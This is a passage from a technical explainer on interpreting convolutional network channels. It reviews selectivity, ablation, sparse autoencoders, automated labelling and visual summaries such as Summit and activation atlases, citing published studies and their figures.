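A face with a = 10 and b = 0 gives p = 7.1 and q = −7.1. A wheel with a = 0 and b = 10 gives p = 7.1 and q = 7.1. The tile for p would light up equally for faces and wheels. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it before applying its own weights, and the network's outputs would be exactly the same.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Training had evidently lined up many concepts with single channels, which is a good reason to draw a mosaic of channels instead of random mixtures. The test doesn't rule out that another set of directions would be better than the channels.

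### Counting misses and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded the activations of Caffe's AlexNet for all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They looked at most of conv5's channels and more than half of the units in fc6 and fc7. One unit in fc6, number 1199, looks like an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies:

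| Measure for unit 1199 | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among its top 60 images | 59 |
| Class selectivity, from 0 to 1 | 0.92 |
| Share of all 1,241 Monarch photographs in the top 60 | 5% |
| Monarch photographs with an activation of zero | 72 |

Class selectivity compares the average activation for one class, μ, with the average for all other photographs, μ′:

selectivity = (μ − μ′) / (μ + μ′)

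The unit's average activation for Monarchs is 39.2, so a selectivity of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other photographs. A unit with a score this high can still produce many false alarms, because there are about 580 other photographs for every Monarch. By these figures, Monarchs account for only around 4% of the unit's total activation.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-Monarch photographs that make the unit fire. The gap for unit 1199 was 0.82. They write that over 99% of the firings at this threshold were false alarms, but that figure is slightly too high. The 72 Monarch photographs with zero activation limit the hit rate to about 94%, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 12%. At those limits, there would be roughly 88,000 false alarms and 1,169 hits, so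 false alarms would make up 98.7% of the firings.

No other unit did much better. In the best case, 8% of the photographs in a class produced higher activations than any photograph from outside it. The paper's title asks whether hidden layers contain object detectors, and the paper concludes that they do not.

This is a fair criticism of the name, but two features of the test make the units look worse than they are. First, each class is rare. If a detector caught 90% of Monarchs and fired on only 1% of other photographs, 87% of the photographs it fired on in this collection would still not be Monarchs. Second, the label covers only Monarchs, so when any of the several other kinds of butterfly in ImageNet activates the unit, it counts as a false alarm. Gale and colleagues think that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, and it might be quite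 a good detector of that feature.

They also examined the channels with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. None of these channels had buses in even 75% of its top 60 images. The labels may again be part of the reason, since ImageNet gives each photograph one label and a bus in the background of a street scene would count as an error.

### Deleting a channel

Even if a channel responds to every face and nothing else, the network might not rely on it. The usual test is ablation, setting the channel to zero for every photograph and measuring how much worse the network performs.

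Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted whole feature maps and compared the damage with each map's class selectivity. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deleting highly selective maps did no more harm than deleting unselective ones. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, deleting highly selective maps did less harm, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

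This result was uncomfortable for anyone who draws feature maps, since the most selective channels make the best pictures. It applies less clearly to channel 151. Faces occur in photographs of many ImageNet classes, so a perfect face channel could have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as faces.

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the deletions but measured accuracy for each class separately. One conv5 channel in a scene-recognition AlexNet had beds in its top images. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points, so such damage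 is hard to detect from overall accuracy.

Deleting a channel whose most strongly activating images included waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. For more than half of the conv5 channels, deleting the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Picking the worst-hit class out of hundreds exaggerates the damage, because some class will always do badly by luck. Each ImageNet class had only 50 test photographs, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by two percentage points. Zhou and colleagues' best evidence against this objection comes from a comparison with random directions. They rotated the channels into random mixtures, as Bau and colleagues had, deleted one mixture and rotated the rest back. This lowered the worst-hit class's accuracy by less than deleting a real channel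 did, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

Concept labels also help predict which class will lose the most accuracy when a channel is deleted. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction using only how well the channel matched each Broden concept. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 39% of the time, far better than chance with 365 classes.

Deleting a single channel does little harm to accuracy on most classes, because other channels carry similar information. Deleting the five channels that mattered most to a class cut accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and deleting ten cut it by more than 40, while deleting randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. If deleting a channel has no effect, the channel might therefore be useless, or other channels might be substituting for it.

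*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered to particular classes, some to most classes and some to none. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews the conflicting results and notes that deleting a unit sometimes impairs a class other than the one it was selective for. It adds that deletion can reveal only what a trained network relies on, not whether the network needed to learn selective units to perform well.

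Setting a channel to zero is only one way to remove it. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a channel at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, so the size of the damage depends partly on the replacement value.

### Concepts spread over many channels

Conv5 has 256 channels, too few for every object, part, texture and colour in a large photo collection to have its own. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) use this count to argue that networks must represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels, and they measure how much a combination helps.

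They used the same thresholds and pixel labels as Network Dissection. For each concept, they first found the single channel that marked its pixels best. They then learned a weight w for every channel and predicted that a pixel showed the concept if:

Σ w(k) · fires(k) > 0

Here fires(k) is 1 if the activation of channel *k* is above its threshold at that position and 0 otherwise. A "dog" combination might give positive weights to channels for fur and muzzles and a negative weight to a channel for grass, so that grass alone would not count as a dog.

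In conv5, the combination of channels matched or beat the best single channel for 76% of concepts at marking the right pixels, and for 88% at detecting whether the concept was in the image. Most of the concepts on which it did worse had very few training examples or were very small. A few channels were often enough. For marking pixels, performance peaked at about eight channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

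These figures are consistent with some single channels having clear meanings, and the channels with the highest weights were often the ones that did best alone. But for many photographs of dogs, the best "dog" channel marked no correct pixels, so a viewer who watched only that channel's tile would conclude that the network had missed the dog.

A single channel can also match several labels. Conv5 channel 66 responded to sheep, cows and horses, apparently because it had learned to detect the torso of a farm animal. Broden has no label for that single concept, so matching several labels doesn't necessarily make a channel polysemantic. The conv5 channel that responds to dog faces and flowers is much more likely to be polysemantic.

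If a combination of channels can detect dogs, the layer contains information about dogs, but the network may not extract that information in the same way, or use it at all.

Fong and Vedaldi also suggest a better way to choose example images for a gallery. They sort the images by how well the marked pixels match the concept, leave out those with no match, and show one example from each tenth of the range. With the combinations of channels for "dog" and "airplane", the marked area was still informative for most of the weaker examples. With the best single channel, it was informative only near the top of the range, which is the part an ordinary gallery shows.

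### Better directions to display

Net2Vec needs a list of concepts and labelled examples of each. A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful combinations without either. It is a small extra network that takes all the activations at one position in a layer, turns them into a longer list of numbers called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i)

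Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, f(i) is the strength of feature *i*, and d(i) is its direction, the pattern of channels it stands for. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

Suppose three channels output 5, 3, 0 for a left-bending curve and 5, 0, 3 for a right-bending one. The first channel is equally bright for both, so its tile looks polysemantic. The autoencoder could learn the two patterns as separate directions, with one feature active for left-bending curves and another for right-bending ones. Each feature has a value at every position, so software can draw it as a map, like a channel.

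In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this to five early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Researchers had already found a family of channels that detect curves at different angles, but some angles had no channel. Using artificial images of curves, Gorton showed that several features respond to the missing angles, so the network does detect those curves, even though a mosaic of its channels doesn't show it.

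One channel in the layer mixed3b responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The feature for both orientations got weaker, and the features for one orientation got stronger. This supports the suspicion but also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

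Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. Some of the autoencoders covered only one branch of a layer, to save computation. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so those autoencoders would have missed some. Gorton also found that a popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 handled local response normalisation slightly differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. It is worth checking for this kind of difference before comparing channels with published descriptions.

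Two papers from 2025 extend the approach. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* follows up on the question of branches and also reports features spread across layers. *SALVE* trains an autoencoder on the 512 numbers that ResNet-18 produces by averaging its final feature maps, so its features can be plotted as bars but not as maps.

Features can need as much checking as channels. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), which is mainly about transformers, top images may fail to explain a feature that doesn't correspond to one place in the picture. There are also many more features to look at, up to eight times as many as channels in Gorton's work, so the mosaic grows by the same factor.

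### Can people predict what a channel will do?

Researchers can also test a visualisation by measuring whether it helps people make correct predictions. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference pictures for a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthesised images or real photographs, and included examples of what activates the channel least.

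Participants scored 82% with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating reference picture, instead of nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones, the scores fell to 65% and 73% respectively. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing channels known for clear visualisations made little difference.

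People plainly learn something from galleries of top images, but the researchers designed the task to get the best possible performance. One of the two new photographs came from the very top of the channel's range and the other from the very bottom. A channel that responds to dogs and, less strongly, to flowers would be easy in this test, because the test would never include the flowers. The reference photographs also came from the same extreme end of the same dataset as the correct answers, which probably gave them an advantage over synthesised images.

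Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in the second, which gave the same overall result. *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) is a later study whose title is its main finding, so there is no reason to expect a bigger network to have clearer channels.

Gale and colleagues asked a harder question and got a much worse result. They showed people 100 synthesised images for each channel or unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the conv5 channels (about 11 out of 256), compared with 59% of the output units, each of which has a known class. Even when viewers agree, they may not have found what the channel mostly responds to. Viewers saw dogs in the images for conv5 channel 183, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but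 the channel was most selective for the class "monitor".

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises the more basic concern that someone could alter a network so that its feature visualisations mislead. Synthesised images look so unlike photographs that a network could process the two differently, in which case the visualisations would reveal little about how it processes photographs. Maps drawn from real photographs don't have this particular weakness.

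### Labels written by software

Much recent research tries to automate the naming of channels, because naming thousands by hand is slow. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to improve a channel's label over several rounds, and claims the best results so far. The paper notes that the method may explore only one meaning of a polysemantic channel. The method also depends on models that work well in the subject area, which is a problem for medical scans and satellite images.

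*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether software writes better labels when it is also given contrasting examples. This addresses a weakness of top images, since photographs of dogs on grass fit "dog", "grass" and "animal outdoors" equally well. The paper tests channels from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, among others, but first averages each map over all its positions, so the labels describe which photographs activate a channel, not where in them it responds.

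A label is only as trustworthy as the method used to score it, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts the main methods into a common framework. They include showing people the top images, calculating the IoU with labelled pixels, and correlating the real activations with those a language model predicts from the label. Showing people the top images is perhaps still the most common, according to the paper, but it cannot detect a label that is too broad. If a channel responds only to dogs, every top image also fits "animal", so "animal" gets a perfect score even though the channel does not respond to cats or horses.

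Checking a random sample of photographs would reveal such mistakes, but it would waste most of the raters' time. In the collection of 100,000 photographs described above, a random thousand would include only about ten faces. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which picks the more informative photographs more often and gives them less weight in the result to correct for this. A photograph ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. The paper reports that this cuts the cost of labelling by a factor of about 30, which greatly weakens the case for testing only the top images.

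### What looking contributes

Displaying feature maps still has a use despite these results, because most of the tests began with somebody looking at one. Zhou and colleagues saw waterfalls in a channel's top images, then found that deleting the channel reduced accuracy on the classes those images had suggested. The study of the maze-solving network also began with channels that the researchers picked out by eye.

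Automatic tests also depend on a list of things to test for. Broden's 1,197 concepts don't include bright lines caused by zero padding, a fault that researchers found because it looked wrong. Displaying activations is an easy way to find hypotheses that nobody would have listed, as long as the viewer treats them as hypotheses.

Testing whether channel 151 detects faces would take a few days at most. About 400 varied photographs of faces would give its hit rate to within about five percentage points. Measuring its false-alarm rate would take more photographs, because if the channel fires on 1% of pictures without a face, a thousand such pictures will produce only about ten false alarms. Some of these pictures should be difficult cases, such as dolls, clocks and bare shoulders. The tester should also look at examples from the whole range of activations, as Gorton did by sampling from ten equal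 intervals between zero and the maximum.

Deleting the channel would then show which classes depend on it. If faces help the network recognise neck braces, deleting the channel should reduce accuracy on neck braces more than deleting other channels at random.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a face before looking at the results. Channel 151's responses to cats and lions count as false alarms if the label is "human face" and as hits if it is "face", so the choice of label could determine whether the channel is rated a poor detector or a good one.

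## Summarising more channels and images than a screen can show

A mosaic works for CaffeNet because its widest convolutional layers have only 384 maps. The last block of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 maps of 7×7. At one pixel per activation, a grid of 46 by 45 tiles takes up 322×315 pixels, less than the 550×550 mosaic of CaffeNet's first layer. But a 7×7 map means little unless the viewer can see which part of the photograph each square covers. If every tile showed its map over a copy of the photograph 100 pixels wide, the mosaic would measure 4,600×4,500 pixels and fill ten full-HD screens. Looking at each tile for two seconds would take over an hour.

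That hour would cover one layer and one photograph. ResNet-50's convolutions have 26,560 channels in total, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs. Any display of them all has to leave out nearly everything, and the methods below differ mainly in what they leave out.

### Sorting and selecting channels

The simplest remedy is to keep the mosaic, put the strongest maps first and show only the first few dozen. Maps can be ranked by their maximum activation, which favours small, intense spots, or by their average, which favours responses that cover much of the photograph.

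Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, sort GoogLeNet's channels at a single position from strongest to weakest activation and represent each with a synthesised image. The viewer sees a short row of pictures, such as floppy ears, snouts and fur, instead of channel numbers.

A channel with a high activation may still have little effect on the prediction. Olah and colleagues therefore also rank channels by their estimated effect on a class score. The estimate is the channel's activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with it. A channel with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.01 has an estimated effect of 0.1, so it ranks below a channel with an activation of 0.05 and a rate of 4, whose estimated effect is 0.2. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, which is only roughly true when several layers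 lie between the two.

Sorting also means that tiles no longer have fixed places. If a live viewer sorts every frame, tiles swap places whenever someone moves, so viewers can't follow a channel. Sorting once on a sample of photographs and keeping that order avoids this.

Sorting by correlation puts maps that are bright in the same places next to each other, so twenty near-copies look like one patch of the mosaic. A program can start with any map and repeatedly place the most similar remaining map after it. ResNet-50's last block has about 2.1 million pairs of channels, and comparing every pair over 49 positions takes roughly 100 million multiplications, a seventh of a CaffeNet forward pass. But 49 positions are too few for reliable correlations. Even if the positions were independent, about 5% of unrelated pairs, or some 100,000, would have a correlation stronger than 0.28 by chance. Using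 the positions of a hundred photographs would shrink these chance correlations to about a tenth of their size.

### Averaging a layer into one picture

A program can also average all the maps of a layer. This gives a single picture of where the layer responded, at the cost of every trace of which channel did. Deep layers give a coarse picture, and shallow ones give a sharp picture cluttered with edges that don't matter to the answer. VisualBackProp, a method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed for a network that steers a car, combines the two:

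1. Average the maps of each convolutional layer after ReLU, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Take the averaged map of the deepest layer and scale it up to the size of the layer before. The software does this with a deconvolution whose weights are all 1, so each value is simply copied to every position in its window, and overlapping copies add up.
3. Multiply the result, position by position, by the averaged map of that earlier layer.
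4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the input, then rescale the final mask to run from 0 to 1.

In one dimension, with windows of two that don't overlap, a single round looks like this:

```
deep layer, averaged        0   2
scaled up                   0 0 2 2
earlier layer, averaged     3 1 0 4
product                     0 0 0 8
```

The earlier layer responded at the first position but the deep layer did not, so the 3 disappears. The 4 remains because both layers responded at its position.

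The steering network has ten convolutional layers with a total of 736 maps. The maps shrink from 123×638 positions in the first layer to 1×17 in the last. Reducing all the maps to one mask took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop GPU. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit, took 24.6 milliseconds on the same machine. At 30 frames a second, relevance propagation would take most of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame.

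Bojarski and colleagues show masks that settle on the lane markings during training, although the network learned only from camera images and steering angles. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappears and the mask moves to the right one. On a sharp turn, where the steering angle was about 21 degrees off, the mask highlighted a poor cue. These are selected frames, and the researchers also compared the method with relevance propagation by eye, noting that no standard measure for such methods existed.

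Their own analysis shows what the mask leaves out. For a pixel with value x, and with the sums running over all routes from that pixel to the last convolutional layer:

contribution = x · Σ Π (w · a / (a + b))

mask = c · x · Σ Π a

Here w is the weight of each connection on the route, a is the activation it leads to, b is the amount that the bias subtracts, and c is a constant. The fraction a / (a + b) is the share of a unit's total that remains after the bias is applied. For the vertical edge filter with a total of 12 and a bias of −2, this share is 10/12. The mask has neither this fraction nor the weights.

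Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when filters are small, because each pixel then has few routes. But even with few routes, one negative weight turns a contribution from positive to negative, so an area that suppresses the later layers can look as bright in the mask as one that excites them.

The mask also reflects the network only up to its last convolutional layer. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the method ignores the fully connected layers, so it is hard to say that the mask shows what drove the output. A photograph's mask is the same whether the class being explained is "tabby cat" or "red fox", whereas Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each class. VisualBackProp is best seen as a quick way to show where the network found something, and it adapts easily to other architectures. *VisualBackProp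 for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018) applies it to residual networks with one scaling step per block, using the maps at the block's output.

### Grouping channels by factorisation

Between 528 separate maps and one average there is room for a handful of maps, each standing for channels that respond together. Olah and colleagues find them by matrix factorisation. The software first rearranges a layer's activations into a table V with one row per position and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to V:

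V ≈ W · H

With k groups, W has k columns, which record how strongly each group is present at each position. H has k rows, which record how much of each channel belongs to each group. The software chooses both tables to make the squared differences between V and W · H as small as possible. In non-negative matrix factorisation, neither table may contain negative numbers, so groups can only add up and never cancel. This suits activations after ReLU. Four positions and three channels are enough to show the idea:

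```
              V            W           H
position 1    4 2 0        2 0         group 1   2 1 0
position 2    2 1 0        1 0         group 2   0 0 3
position 3    0 0 3        0 1
position 4    2 1 3        1 1
```

The first two channels always respond in the same proportion, so they form group 1, and the third forms group 2 by itself. At position 4 both groups are present, and (2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 3) gives the original row. Each column of W, laid out in the shape of the photograph, is a new map that software can draw like any other. But the map's brightness has no fixed meaning, because doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves the product unchanged.

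A notebook for Lucid, a visualisation library, applies this to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It reduces the 528 channels of the GoogLeNet layer mixed4d to six groups and estimates how much each group raises or lowers two class scores:

| Group, from left to right in the photograph | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
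| 5 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

The dog is presumably on the left. Groups 1 and 2 are evidence for the Labrador, while groups 5 and 6 are evidence for the cat and against the dog. A mosaic of 528 tiles would contain the same information, but few people would find it there. These effects are linear estimates, like the ones for single channels, and the notebook doesn't check them by deleting a group and running the network again.

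The layer has 528 channels at 14×14 positions, or 103,488 activations, while the two tables for six groups hold only 4,344 numbers. The lost detail comes mostly from weak channels, because the software minimises squared error. A map that is 200 times weaker than another counts 40,000 times less, so a faint but important channel can drop out altogether. To find what caused the prediction, Olah and colleagues suggest factorising the estimated effects instead of the activations.

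The user also has to choose the number of groups (the notebook uses six for the dog and cat and five for a photograph of flowers). The groups describe only one photograph. According to Olah and colleagues, reusing them on another would not be effective, so "group 3" in one picture does not correspond to "group 3" in the next.

Activations before ReLU can be negative, which rules out standard non-negative matrix factorisation. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation allows negative numbers in one of the two factor matrices. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) apply it to language models and report that it finds interpretable features.

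### Comparing photographs in a table

The methods described so far summarise the activations for one photograph. ActiVis, which Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built with engineers at Facebook, shows activations for many inputs side by side. Each row of its display is one input or a group of inputs, each column is a unit of the chosen layer, and a darker dot means a stronger activation. The first design showed one input at a time, so users could not compare inputs. For a convolutional layer, ActiVis first reduces each feature map to one number, such as its maximum, so the table doesn't show where in the image the activation occurred.

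Each group row shows the average activations of the inputs in that group. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per input, and let S be a table with one row per input and one column per group, containing a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product SᵀA then contains the sums for every group, and dividing by the group sizes gives the averages. This computation takes about as long as testing the network on the same data, and the tool has handled a dataset of 5 million examples.

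Sorting the columns by their average for one class makes that class's row fade smoothly from dark to light. A misclassified input stands out if its row doesn't follow the same fade. But an average of 5 could come from a channel whose activation is 5 for every photograph, or from one whose activation is 10 for half of them and 0 for the rest. Some Facebook researchers warned that adding statistics such as the variance could mislead too. Kahng and colleagues instead added a scatter plot that places inputs with similar activations close together.

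They also held a one-hour session with each of three Facebook staff who worked with text classifiers. After about 20 minutes of questions and an introduction to the tool, the participants tried it on their own models. One noticed that some units never became active and that texts with little in common produced similar rows, and decided to change the training settings. The paper doesn't report whether that improved the model.

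### From channels to a map of one class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) summarises all the photographs of a class in one diagram. It runs GoogLeNet on all of ImageNet's training photographs and keeps only the maximum of each feature map. For each photograph and layer, it then records the strongest channels, stopping before their sum passes 3% of the total. If the maxima add up to 1,000 and the largest are 14, 9, 6 and 5, it records three channels, because the first three add up to 29 and the fourth would take the sum past 30. Counting how often each channel is recorded across a class's photographs shows which channels are regularly among the strongest.

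The diagram also needs connections between layers. For each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, the software convolves the earlier channel's map with the matching slice of the later channel's filter. This produces one of the intermediate maps that CNN Explainer animates, and the software takes its maximum value. For each later channel, it records the five earlier channels with the highest values. It then applies PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages by their links, to pick the channels and connections that matter most for the class.

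Taking maxima hides suppression. In the earlier example, three incoming maps contributed 3, −5 and 0.5 at one position. The −5 determined the outcome, but Summit would record the 3.

The best-known result concerns the tench, a fish. Its diagram has many channels for fingers, hands and people, and no channel for fish or scales until a middle layer. Most of the training photographs of tench show someone holding the fish. The diagram for the lionfish, a venomous fish that people seldom hold, has no channels for people. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people detectors to recognise a tench.

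The evidence suggests that the channels for hands raised the tench score but doesn't establish it, because those channels would be active in photographs full of hands either way. Covering the hands, or deleting those channels and measuring the accuracy on tench, would have tested the claim.

Summit also showed that five channels were among the strongest for every class. One of them, channel 67 in the layer mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image, a pattern that resembles the lines caused by zero padding. Hohman and colleagues removed all five and reran the whole analysis. Any method that ranks channels by strength will place such channels near the top, so it makes sense to look for them first.

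### Activation atlases

A channel-by-channel count doesn't show which channels respond together. An activation atlas is built from these combinations, recorded as activation vectors. Each vector lists all the channels' activations at one position in one photograph. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) make an atlas of a GoogLeNet layer in four steps.

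They first run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and take the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. In layer mixed4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers each.

Next, the UMAP algorithm places each vector on a flat map, keeping similar vectors close together as far as two dimensions allow. The map's axes have no inherent meaning.

They then draw a grid over the map and average all the vectors that fall into the same cell.

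Finally, they synthesise an image for each average, using much the same method as for a single channel but with the whole pattern as the target. They also label each cell with the class that its pattern supports most, using the same linear estimate as before.

In the result for mixed4c, animal heads fill one corner, with fur and legs below them. Further down, the pictures change from bare ground to beaches to open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. The method doesn't need a list of concepts as input, which is its main advantage over Network Dissection.

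Carter and colleagues also compared the patterns that support two similar classes. One pattern that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball, so they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The top class changed to "great white shark" when the ball was small and to "baseball" when it was larger.

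They tried ten such pasted patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the prediction changed to the intended class in about two of every five cases, or about half when they could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the ball was doing more than covering up part of the whale. This evidence is much stronger than the support for most findings from a display, although it comes from a single network, and they say that not every pair of classes yields a patch that works.

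The atlas loses rare things most easily. A million photographs contain about 1,000 of each class. If an object fills 5% of the area of each photograph in its class, sampling one random position per photograph will hit it about 50 times. In a 20×20 grid, the average cell holds 2,500 vectors, so even if all 50 landed in the same cell, they would barely affect that cell's picture. A finer grid would help, but it would again produce too many tiles.

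Flattening the map to two dimensions causes other losses. Two patterns far apart on the page may be close in the original 512 dimensions, and different UMAP settings can give a different layout. Similar features also turn up in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. Carter and colleagues admit that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks, so an atlas won't show what a change in training did.

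### Searching the channels with words

Users have to browse an atlas, whereas SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) lets them search for channels by typing a word. It uses CLIP, a model that converts both images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar lists. For each channel, SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate it most, converts them with CLIP and averages the lists. It also converts the typed word with CLIP, then ranks the channels by how similar their averaged lists are to the word's list. Researchers can also use the channels' averaged lists to label channels automatically and to compare networks.

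With lists of 512 numbers, searching the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last block takes about a million multiplications, so results appear almost instantly. But the search uses only each channel's top images. It would probably find CaffeNet's conv5 channel 2, whose top nine images contain dog faces and no flowers, when given "dog" but miss it when given "flower". The results therefore need the same checks as any other channel label.

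### What can run beside a camera

| Method | Preparation | For each new frame |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by strength | none | live |
| Sorting by correlation | one pass over a sample of photographs | live, in the fixed order |
| VisualBackProp | none | live |
| Factorisation | none | close to live, but without images for the groups |
| ActiVis | about as long as testing the network | can add a row to the table |
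| Summit | a few minutes for one class on one GPU, under 24 hours for all 1,000 on eight | not designed for it |
| Activation atlas | several minutes to several hours | not designed for it |

The entry for factorisation is an estimate. Two hundred rounds of a standard algorithm on the six-group example need about 250 million multiplications, roughly a third as many as a CaffeNet forward pass. Synthesising a picture for each group takes much longer. The groups would also change from frame to frame, so a live display would flicker for reasons unrelated to the scene.

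A finished atlas could still be useful in a live viewer. For each of the 196 positions in a frame, the program would find the most similar of 400 cell averages and light up that cell. This takes about 40 million multiplications per frame, which a laptop can easily handle. Someone holding up a baseball could then see whether the shark's teeth light up. The program should also show how close each match is, because an object unlike anything in the million photographs would still light up some cell.
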